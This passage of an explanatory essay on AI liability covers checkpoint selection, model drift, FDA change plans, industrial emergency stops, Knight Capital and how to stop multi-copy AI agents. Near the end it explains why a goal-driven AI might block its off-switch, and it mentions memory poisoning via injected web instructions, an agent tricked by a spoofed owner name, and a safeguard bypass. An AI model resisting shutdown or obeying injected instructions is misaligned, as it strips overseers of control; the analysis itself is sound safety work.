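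Suppose the packer sues the robot's maker in California for negligence. The new law bars the maker from pleading that the robot acted on its own. The maker can still present evidence that the robot learned the shortcut after delivery, that the maker's tests did not reveal this, and that the manager ignored two complaints. These are nearly the same facts under different legal headings, so the law may change the outcome less than its wording suggests. It will matter most where a defendant has little defense beyond the claim that the machine made the decision.

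## Does freezing make a system predictable enough to answer for?

A maker that freezes its warehouse robot before delivery cannot tell a court that the robot learned a dangerous shortcut afterwards, so it has to defend the robot it tested. Whether that is fair depends on how well the tests predict what a frozen system will do once people start using it.

### Deciding that a system is good enough

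Suppose a company trains a program to find broken bones in X-rays. Before testing, the company decides that the program must read at least 91% of X-rays correctly. The order matters because a company that sees the results first can always choose a threshold that its program has passed.

The company also needs X-rays that were not used in training, since a program can score well on familiar images by memorising them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) distinguishes between training data, used to set the weights, tuning data, used to compare a few candidate models, and test data, used to measure the chosen model's performance. The FDA recommends that the test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the other two sets.

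Developers need separate tuning data because training produces many versions of a model. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and usually keep only one. Suppose the company saves 20 checkpoints, each of which would read 90% of X-rays correctly in the long run, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Luck moves each score up or down by about one percentage point, so a single checkpoint has roughly a 15% chance of reaching 91%. If luck affects each checkpoint independently, the chance that at least one of the 20 will reach 91% is over 95%. The company would then release a program that falls short of the company's standard and is no better than the 19 it rejected.

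Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) compared many ways of predicting people's life outcomes and, to address it, chose the best method on one sample and measured its performance on another. Real checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so luck inflates the best score less than in the example.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score can make a model look much better than it is. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained networks to recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity. When they chose among 80 checkpoints (copies saved during training) instead of five, one network's score rose by 6.24 points on the recordings they had used to choose. On other recordings from the same sessions it fell by 1.24 points, which could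 have been chance. In a second experiment, which used separate recording sessions for training and testing, part of the gain was real. On one dataset, the same type of network gained 8.06 points on the recordings used for choosing and 4.47 on the others. Because the inflation varies, a developer has to test the chosen model again on fresh data rather than subtract a standard amount from its best score.

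Choosing a checkpoint carefully may also achieve very little. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied language models during a final round of training, mostly on mathematics problems. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. But when the researchers picked the checkpoint that solved the most of about 300 practice problems, it scored only 0.01 points higher than the last checkpoint on new problems. The uncertainty range was −0.33 to 0.35, so they could not tell whether choosing had helped.

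Companies face the same temptation on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few favoured companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best, which inflated their rankings. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, mention that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 this way before one release. They also checked 394 claims from a different leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 cases the lead was too small to rule out chance, even assuming no private testing. A high ranking is therefore poor evidence that a system is good enough to release.

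### What a freeze secures

Once the company freezes its chosen checkpoint, the hospital's program has the same weights as the one the company tested. The test results therefore still describe the program for as long as the hospital uses it.

Continual learning removes this assurance. Hatherley and Sparrow describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system learning from new data overwrites what it learned earlier and suddenly performs badly. They also warn about people who deliberately feed a system false data. Corrupting what an adaptive medical program learns may affect every later patient, whereas deceiving a locked one affects individual results.

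But freezing also preserves any mistake that the tests missed. Hatherley and Sparrow recall a program that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It learned to classify patients with asthma as low risk. These patients had survived more often, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively. A doctor who relied on the program might have sent such patients home. Test data from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern, so the program could have passed its test despite this mistake.

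### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

Suppose the company tests its frozen program on 3,000 X-rays and finds no serious mistake. If the true rate of serious mistakes is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result from *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants to know how high *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

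For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 tests, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

If people use the program a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 serious mistakes a day. The true number may be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 1,000. To bring the limit down to one mistake a day, the company would need about three million tests without a serious mistake. If it had found a single mistake in its 3,000 tests, the limit would have risen to about 0.16%, or 1,600 mistakes a day.

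The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Taking 100 X-rays from each of 30 patients gives 3,000 images but much less information than taking one from each of 3,000 patients. Suo and colleagues handled this problem properly in their first experiment, where they completed 300 training runs but calculated their uncertainty from the 15 people whose brains they had recorded.

The limit on the failure rate also holds only for inputs like those in the test. A system that made no errors on adults' X-rays could still fail often on children's. This problem is worse for chatbots because users choose the inputs, and some look for ones that cause trouble. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards were looking for a way to do so, and a random sample of ordinary requests would probably have missed the one they found.

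As with Matthias's lifts, the overall failure rate does not show whom the failures will affect. The X-ray company cannot predict which patient's fracture its program will miss, but it knows that it may be accepting up to one serious mistake in every 1,000 readings.

### How frozen systems become less accurate

The 0.1% limit also has no expiry date, although the conditions behind it may change. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured how the error of frozen models changes as they age. They paired each of 32 sets of records, on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, with four standard types of model, which gave 128 combinations. In thousands of simulated releases, they trained a model on one year of records, left it unchanged, and divided its later error by its error when new. A result of 2 would mean that the error had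 doubled.

In 91% of the pairings, the models got worse with age. Some declined gradually, while others barely changed for years. One neural network predicted well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, but a simpler model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the typical error stayed fairly low but the worst errors grew, so an operator who watched only the average would have missed the problem.

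Vela and colleagues deliberately chose records without sudden changes, so an operator might get no warning from the incoming data that a model was about to fail. But the 91% figure counts how often models got worse and doesn't measure how much harm this would do. Eleven of the 32 datasets were share prices, and some of the decline there may have come from a limitation of the random forest, one of the four model types. It cannot predict a value higher than any in its training data, so if a price keeps rising, its predictions will eventually be too low. The study did not include language models.

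More recent work has measured how well language models perform as medical records change. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* tested models on radiology reports from 2018 to 2022 after training them on reports from 2017. It scored them in 90-day windows using F1, which falls when a model misses fractures or reports false ones and reaches 1 when it does neither. With ordinary training, the smallest model averaged 0.615, and its scores typically varied by about 0.1 between windows. A model roughly four times larger averaged 0.871 and varied by about 0.06. Impression-regularized finetuning, a training method that uses the summary at the end of a radiologist's report, raised both averages and made the scores steadier.

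These figures show that a frozen model's accuracy can change from one season to the next, but they don't show a steady decline. Patients' ages, the share of patients with fractures, and the wording of reports all changed over the period. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, since a 90-day window may contain few fractures. The improvement from better training suggests that a developer can reduce the problem before freezing the model.

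Vela and colleagues explain why retraining, the obvious remedy, is difficult. Someone has to notice that the model needs it, which requires recent examples with correct answers. A hospital can ask a second radiologist to check this week's X-rays, but if a program predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within five years, the correct answer may take five years to arrive. Retraining can also introduce new faults, for which the company may be held responsible, but leaving an outdated model alone risks harm too.

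### Locked and adaptive medical software

The FDA's distinction between locked and adaptive software led to a dispute over whether locking deals with the main danger. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that it does not. They were more worried about changes in the patients or in what the same symptoms mean, and about models whose results are unstable. A locked program could fail if, for example, a hospital began to treat older people or a new virus made a cough a sign of a different disease. They therefore wanted regulators and others to monitor medical AI continuously, whether or not it keeps learning.

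Hatherley and Sparrow give more weight to the benefits of learning. An implant that predicts epileptic seizures could adjust to one person's body, and a hospital's program could adjust to patients missing from its original training data. But doctors might not be able to keep up with a program that keeps changing. A patient returning for robotic surgery might face different risks from last time, and the surgeon might be unable to explain the difference. Hatherley and Sparrow also suggest that regulators would have to monitor every copy separately, which would be expensive.

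Hospitals can keep their copies the same through federated learning, in which they train a shared model without handing over their patients' records. This makes the copies easier to monitor but gives up some of the benefit of learning locally. A shared model may suit most patients across all hospitals but serve a minority at one of them badly.

Babic and colleagues are right that a locked program still needs monitoring. Even identical copies need checking at each site, because one hospital may buy new scanners while another starts admitting sicker patients. But locking does make a bad result easier to trace. If a locked program begins to miss fractures, something must have changed in the patients, the equipment or the way staff use it. With an adaptive program, the cause might also be something it learned recently. That difference matters when deciding whether the hospital or the maker should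 answer for the missed fractures.

### Changes that regulators approve in advance

The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes described in it without applying to the FDA again each time. The FDA's guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how they will be developed and tested, and assess their benefits and risks, and the August 2025 reissue keeps these recommendations. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may be breaking the law.

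The X-ray company might plan to retrain its program every three months on images from new makes of scanner. Its plan would state in advance how accurate each new version must be. If the plan required 91% accuracy and the spring version scored 89%, the company could not release that version under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to turn a program for finding fractures into one for finding tumours, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use.

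A plan can also cover continual learning. The FDA says it will consider updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go. It asks them to say whether every copy will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately. A manufacturer therefore has to say which changes it will allow and how it will reject a bad version, but it does not have to predict exactly what its program will learn. This is a reasonable answer to Matthias's worry about unpredictable learning.

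But frequent updates make it harder to collect enough evidence. If the X-ray program changes every night and the company tests each version on 300 new cases, finding no failures shows only that this version's failure rate is below about 1%. If the company freezes the program for ten nights and still tests 300 new cases a night, it has 3,000 results for one version, and finding no failures shows that the rate is below about 0.1%. Tuesday's program will usually resemble Monday's, so Monday's tests are still useful, but it is hard to say how useful. The company could reuse the same 300 cases every night, but if it kept the version that scored best on them, the winner's curse would again inflate that version's score.

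The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include some used in medicine, hiring and lending. When these rules take effect, a provider whose system keeps learning after release will have to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a lending program wrongly rejects applicants from one district. Because they receive no loans, the new training data don't show whether they would have repaid. Further training may then strengthen the mistaken rule.

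The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Learning that stays within limits the provider set and documented in advance does not count. If another organization substantially modifies a high-risk system, it takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained the X-ray program on its own patients' data could therefore take on those duties in addition to its duties as a user.

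### Why a frozen chatbot or agent still changes

The X-ray program receives an image and returns a reading, so its weights determine most of what it does. An AI agent's behavior also depends on its deployer's instructions, its notes from earlier tasks, the documents it finds and the results its tools return.

A hypothetical agent books business travel. In testing, it always asked before spending more than $200. On Monday the deployer adds an instruction to avoid bothering busy customers. On Tuesday a customer approves a $900 flight, and the agent saves a note that this customer accepts expensive fares. On Wednesday an airline changes its booking tool so that a command that used to reserve a seat now buys it. On Thursday the agent buys a $1,400 ticket that nobody wanted. Its weights have not changed since testing, but the test results no longer describe its behavior well.

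| What can change | How to hold it still | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's instructions | Approve each new version and repeat the tests | Quick corrections |
| Memory | Stop the agent from saving notes, or erase them after each task | Knowledge of the user's preferences |
| Documents and web pages | Let the agent search only a stored collection | Current information |
| Tools | Keep using one version, if the supplier allows it | New features and security repairs |
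| Random choices between possible words | Make the software always pick the likeliest word | Variety, though small technical differences can still alter an answer |

Memory also weakens an advantage that Hatherley and Sparrow see in locked systems. If an attacker hides an instruction on a web page and the travel agent copies it into its notes, the attack can affect later bookings, as if the agent had learned from poisoned data. The deployer can at least read the notes and delete the bad one, which is much easier than finding the effects of poisoned data in the weights.

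Few deployers would want to hold everything in the table constant, because a travel agent that cannot see today's fares is useless. Deployers can still decide what may vary and test the agent across that range, for instance with misleading web pages and notes from several kinds of customer. They can also keep a dated record of the instructions, notes and tool versions, without which an investigator who has the frozen weights may still be unable to reproduce Thursday's purchase. The FDA already treats new types of input and changes to compatible hardware and software as changes that a plan may need to cover.

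Learning that changes a model's weights is more familiar in online recommendations and advertising, where companies often retrain their models on a steady flow of clicks. Hatherley and Sparrow mention people who try to manage what Netflix or Spotify recommends to them, and suspect that doctors might try to steer an adaptive medical program in the same way. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, so continued learning is easier to justify there than in a program that controls a ventilator.

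### Whether this is predictable enough

The gap view is weaker for a frozen system, because its maker had the chance to test the exact system it released. The control view is convincing when a company chose its best checkpoint without using fresh test data, or changed an agent's tools without retesting it.

The argument is less convincing for a radiologist who was on duty when a frozen program had become less accurate. If the hospital never compared the program's readings with correct ones, the radiologist may have had no way to notice, and blaming them would be misplaced. Freezing also makes it easier to organise payment for harm that is nobody's fault, because a measured failure rate helps an insurer decide what to charge, though the insurer would have to keep revising the price as the program's accuracy drifted.

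Hospitals could measure directly how much more predictable freezing makes the X-ray program. Suppose 20 of them used a frozen copy and another 20, chosen at random, used a copy that kept learning. Before the trial, the maker would publish a forecast of the rate of serious mistakes in each group. At 100 X-rays a day, each hospital would produce 73,000 readings in two years, including about 73 serious mistakes if the rate were 0.1%. Radiologists would check enough readings to estimate the true rate in each group, without knowing which copy had produced them.

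The trial would have to compare each group's results with the forecast and with the other groups' results. The learning copies might make fewer mistakes overall but vary so much between hospitals that the maker could not tell any one hospital what to expect. In that case, freezing would make the program more predictable but less safe, and the maker would have to justify choosing one over the other. For AI agents, the trial would need a third group with frozen weights and a working memory. If forecasts for that group were no better than for agents whose weights kept changing, freezing only the weights would give a developer little basis for claiming to know how its agent would behave after release.

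## Can a running system be stopped safely and in time?

Tests before release can only lower the chance that a frozen system will do something dangerous. When it does, someone or something has to stop it before the harm happens, without causing worse harm. Factories, chemical plants and railways had this problem long before AI, and their engineers know a good deal about how stops work and how they fail.

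### From the hazard to the safe state

Safety engineers start by identifying the hazard, which is anything that could hurt someone, such as the weight and speed of a moving machine. Then they look for a safe state, and after that they work out how to get the machine into it. A warehouse robot is usually safe when it stands still with its motors off. But if it has pinned a packer against a shelf, switching it off leaves her pinned, so it has to back away to reach a safe state.

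IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The table applies them to a robot arm swinging a heavy crate.

| Stop category | What the controls do | What happens to the crate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the motors immediately | The arm coasts or sags unless brakes catch it |
| 1 | Use the motors to bring the arm to rest, then cut the power | The arm slows smoothly before its brakes take over |
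| 2 | Use the motors to bring the arm to rest and leave the power on | The arm holds the crate still, but a fault could set it moving again |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but it can throw the crate. A category 1 stop is gentler, but it needs the controls to work for another second or two, and the controls may be what has gone wrong.

A separate standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the stop must override the machine's other functions. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the button by hand, and the reset must not restart it. Engineers usually wire the button so that current flows through it while the machine runs. A broken wire then stops the machine instead of disabling the button, though this causes an occasional unnecessary stop.

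The standards treat an emergency stop as an addition to fences and automatic cut-outs, not a replacement for them. A stop button helps only if someone notices the danger and reaches it, while a fence protects even a worker who is looking the other way.

### The escalator at Davis station

An escalator is about as easy to stop as a machine can be, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the red button. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes later. According to *The Law of Stop*, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the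 button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

The passers-by had far more time than most operators get. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they understood, which a video doesn't show. Someone who saw that the escalator was strangling the man and knew about the button has little excuse. Someone on the staircase alongside may have seen only a man lying down, or may have thought that only staff could stop the escalator.

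The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then began a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. At the end of July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Mans Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that an MBTA spokesperson afterwards repeated that "any member of the public" may press the button. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, since a rider a few steps away is better placed to help than someone on the stairs. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach, so they don't have to search for one in an emergency.

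Making an escalator's emergency stop button easy to find also makes it easy to misuse. The button halts the steps abruptly, which can make riders fall. For ordinary stops, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches. The authority did not publicize its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would press them, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

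Public buttons can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a needless stop. In *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), a Maryland court refused to presume that a store was at fault when its escalator stopped suddenly, because anyone in the store could have pressed the button.

### The chemical plant

Suppose a tank holds chemicals that give off heat as they react. A pump circulates cooling water, and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. Cutting all the power would stop the pump and the stirrer but not the reaction. The mixture would get hotter, the reaction would speed up, and the tank might burst. The operators have to shut off the supply of fresh chemicals, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then turn off the pump.

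Plants have several layers of protection for this. An operator may respond to an alarm. If that fails and, say, the pressure passes a set limit, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves shuts the plant down automatically. Designers often choose valves that move to their safe position if they lose power or signal. The last layers are relief valves and strong walls.

These layers help only if a person or a system recognises the danger. In 2014, a leak of methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, killed four workers at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Alarms had warned of high pressure, but the operators attributed it to a familiar, long-standing problem with liquid collecting in the vent pipes. Frequent harmless alarms make a serious one harder to recognise, and managers who tolerate them share responsibility for the result.

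Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. *The Law of Stop* describes malicious software found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers that would bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

### The railway

A stopped train can endanger the train behind it, so railways divide the line into sections and use signals to admit only one train to each section at a time. But a train may break down where the signals do not protect it.

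In 1898, the rules of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stopped train to walk back along the track at least three quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who heard one go off had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat that as a danger signal, so a breakdown in communication would also stop the train.

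At three miles an hour, the walk took fifteen minutes, and it became less useful as trains got faster. A train braking steadily from speed *v* at a deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 390 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 1,540 metres from 200 km/h. Crews later got radios, lineside telephones and a wire that they could clip across both rails. The signalling system detects the wire as if it were a train and automatically turns the signals behind it to danger.

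Passengers also have an alarm, but on current trains it applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, the driver decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This is sensible because a tunnel is a bad place to stop a smoking train, but it can frighten passengers who expect the train to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They noticed little response, and nobody told them the alarm had reached anyone. Unable to open the doors, about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023, about 100 passengers at Clapham Common let themselves out of a train that had stopped only partly at the platform.

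The delays from false alarms also accumulate. One British train company counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

### Machines that cannot simply be switched off

An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by switching it off, because it needs working controls to land. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model on March 13, 2019, but let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". If the danger lies in one part of the aircraft, the crew may be able to switch off that part and fly on with a backup. Designers have to provide the backup in advance, so they decide how to stop the part years before the emergency.

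The same is true of software that keeps an essential service running. *The Law of Stop* imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, which would take days to recover. If the water company had kept a way to run them manually, it could stop the agent sooner and with less damage.

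A machine can also stand still without being in a safe state. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with 7.7 million litres of crude oil on board. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air slowly leaked out of the brakes, and just before one in the morning the train rolled away. It derailed in the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

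When the firefighters stopped the burning engine, they unknowingly disabled what was holding the train. It is unfair to blame them for following the instructions. An engineer who asked what state the train would be in once the engine was off would have found that too few hand brakes were set.

### How often an untested stop fails

Even a well-designed stop can break without anyone noticing, because people so rarely use it. Suppose the relay that cuts power to a warehouse robot can jam, and nobody would find out until the next test. Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures per hour and *T* the time between tests. Right after a successful test, the chance that the relay has jammed is close to zero. After *t* hours it is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is nearly λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line to λ*T*, and its average over the interval is

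average probability of failure when needed ≈ λ*T*/2.

The relay has a failure rate of 0.000002 per hour, or about one failure in 57 years. If the warehouse tests it once a year, *T* is 8,760 hours and the average is about 0.009, so the stop fails about once in every 114 times it is needed. If the warehouse tests the same relay only every five years, the average rises to about 0.044, or once in 23.

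The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that someone repairs it at once. If the yearly test instead misses a tenth of the faults, because it checks the relay but not the wiring beyond it, those faults can build up for as long as the robot is in use. The average over ten years is then about 0.017 instead of 0.009.

A second relay helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The average chance that both have failed is about (λ*T)²/3, which is one in 10,000 with yearly tests. But if 5% of faults disable both relays at once, perhaps because they share a power supply, the chance rises to about one in 1,900.

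The person who presses the button may matter more than any of this. If that person presses it in time nine times out of ten, the stop with yearly tests fails about 11% of the time, almost always because the person didn't press the button in time. Better electrical parts would have made no difference at Davis station.

Software doesn't wear out like a relay, so the formula fits it less well. A remote stop is more likely to fail because someone changed a password, moved a service to another server or gave the robot a new network address. An operator therefore needs to test the stop after every such change as well as once a year.

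### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A working stop still has to work in time. Engineers can treat this as a budget:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm.

The trading firm Knight Capital exceeded this budget on August 1, 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, later investigated. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) concerns a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program did not learn, but it acted much faster than people could.

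Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, the firm moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete. In late July 2012, it installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server ran Power Peg. Because the completion signal no longer reached Power Peg, the server kept buying and selling. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

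| Step | What happened | What might have saved time |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | From 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails naming the error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up. | An alert that someone had to answer |
| Decide | Staff looked for the cause while the program went on trading. They had no guidance on when to disconnect it. | A rule to disconnect first and find the cause later |
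| Act | Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. | A tested way to cut the program off from the exchanges |

On average, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, though the final loss also depended on the prices it got for the shares. A firm that could afford to lose $20 million would have had about two minutes for all three steps. That might be enough for someone with a tested switch and permission to use it, but it is not enough time to find an old function on one server out of eight.

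An automatic limit would have been much quicker. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight held and those it owed. At the average rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Automatic limits can also halt an unusual but legitimate burst of trading. Knight already accepted that risk in one trading group, where some strategies had automatic shutdowns.

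The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened, so speed was not the only problem. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. It acted against the firm for lacking such controls, not against the technician. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

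People sometimes fail to stop even when a clear rule requires it. Pilots must break off a landing and climb away if their approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited in *The Law of Stop* found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings presumably end well, which tempts pilots to continue the next time. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

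### AI agents on many servers and accounts

An AI agent has the difficulties of both the plant and the railway. A company might run 200 copies of an agent that books business travel. The model runs on one firm's computers, and the program that carries out its instructions runs on another's. The copies hold passwords for e-mail, payment and airline accounts. *The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone could intervene.

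| What someone can cut | What may continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued | Model provider |
| Access to tools and accounts | The program may try again or use another tool | Deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | The program, if it starts again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The agent's program and requests already under way | Model provider |
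| The processors | Copies on other processors | Chip maker or regulator |
| The electricity | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere | Utility or data centre |

The list is not complete. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a shared software repository, which was another channel to cut.

No single cutoff is enough to stop a running system, but ordinary security measures can help a lot. For example, a model can only produce a request to buy a ticket, and the surrounding program buys it through the company's account. Closing that account blocks the purchase whatever the model produces, but only if the agent cannot reopen the account or use another one.

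The order of the cuts also matters. For a runaway travel agent, the company would probably block payments and outgoing mail first, then cancel waiting tasks, shut down every copy of the program, and ask airlines and banks what had already gone through. Before cutting the electricity, it should save the records of what the agent did, because a sudden loss of power can corrupt them.

Suppose one copy has cancelled a traveller's old flight but not yet booked the new one. An immediate stop would leave the traveller without a seat. Something like a category 1 stop would shut the agent down only after it had finished the exchange. But if an attacker has taken control of the agent, giving it time to finish would be a mistake. The company needs both kinds of stop and a rule for choosing between them.

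A shutdown that needs many separate cuts is more likely to fail. If it takes 20 cuts, each as reliable as the relay with yearly tests, at least one cut will fail in about one shutdown in six. A single missed copy can do real damage, as Knight's eighth server did. If each of the travel agent's 200 copies wrongly spends $300 a minute, together they spend $60,000 a minute, and if a shutdown misses ten of them, those ten still spend $3,000 a minute.

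The company can reduce the number of cuts by giving the agents passwords that expire every few minutes unless a central service renews them. It can then stop the agents by not renewing their passwords. As with the plant's valves, a lost connection also leads to a stop. Researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI chips, which would need a new licence from time to time to keep working. However, a fault in the central service would stop every agent at once, including any doing something essential.

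The stop also has to be hard for outsiders to misuse. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. But too much protection can keep someone who needs the stop from using it. If an agent lets a connected oven overheat, a child alone in the kitchen may not have an account that can turn it off. A plain switch on the oven solves this better than any change to the agent's permissions.

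Agents can also leave people very little time. A study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori, which *The Law of Stop* cites, tested a program that watches for agents gradually drifting towards forbidden actions. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that gives about seven seconds' warning. An automatic control can act in that time, but a person who has to read the warning, understand it and find the right switch probably cannot.

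Cutting off the agent cannot undo what it has already done outside its own servers. The company can ask for refunds and restore a database from a backup, but it cannot make people forget a confidential e-mail. After Knight stopped its program, the firm still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions to clear.

It is often easier to delay the harm than to stop the system faster. If the travel agent's e-mails are held for ten minutes and its payments until the end of the day, a supervisor has time to catch many mistakes. The delays make the service slower for customers, but a company that chooses instant payments for convenience also accepts having less time to stop them.

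### Who answers when a stop fails or comes too late

Much of this evidence favours the control view, but it moves the blame away from the person at the switch. Whoever decides how often to test a stop, whether to connect an automatic limit, and how fast a machine may act usually has months to think. Knight's staff had minutes and no procedure, so it would be wrong to blame them for failing to find the right server, though someone who had seen and understood the early e-mails would have less of an excuse.

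The gap view depends on there being a case where the harm came faster than anyone could have stopped the machine, but running it was still reasonable. The vehicle on Mars may be one. Such cases will be rarer among machines that their makers could have slowed down, fenced in or made to wait. The no-fault view is more plausible for failures that remain after sensible precautions, such as careful yearly tests.

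Drills with staged faults can show whether a supervisor is able to stop a machine in time, and they could also compare ways of stopping it. A company might divide its agents at random into three groups. In the first, staff would need a manager's permission to stop an agent. In the second, staff could stop it at once and would have practised doing so. In the third, an automatic limit would stop the agent and then alert a person. The agents would use dummy accounts so that late stops would do no real harm. The company would separately record how long it took to detect the fault, decide to stop the agent and carry out the stop. It would also count copies that kept running, actions it could not reverse, and harm that the stop itself would have caused.

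If staff with practice and permission nearly always stopped the agents in time, but staff who had to ask first did not, the company would be responsible for making them ask. If both groups were too slow but the automatic limit acted in time, it would be unfair to tell a supervisor that they were in control. If all three failed, the company would need to slow the agents down or stop using them for that task. It would take many drills to show that a stop very rarely fails, by the rule of three.

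Such a trial would test whether people and equipment can stop an agent that does not resist. The results would be much weaker evidence about an agent that could recognise a drill or that tried to keep running.

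## Would a capable AI system accept being switched off?

Unlike the escalator at Davis station, an AI system that pursues a goal might try to keep people from switching it off, because it usually can't reach the goal once it is off. People can cut off its accounts or power from outside without its cooperation, but a message telling an agent to shut itself down works only if the agent cooperates.

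### Why a goal can be a reason to keep running

Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point for each bin it delivers and always picks the action with the highest expected score. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before its next delivery, that delivery is worth 0.9 points on average. Blocking the switch would raise this to 1, so the robot would do so if it could, even if nobody had programmed it to protect itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell as saying, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

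The same intermediate step, such as staying in operation, helps with many different goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. When they say a system "prefers" something, they usually mean that the system reliably chooses it, not that it has feelings about it.

However, Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have several goals, and that staying in operation can help with one while hurting another. If the robot also lost 50 points for disobeying an instruction to stop, blocking the switch would no longer raise its total score. So we can't tell whether a system will resist without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

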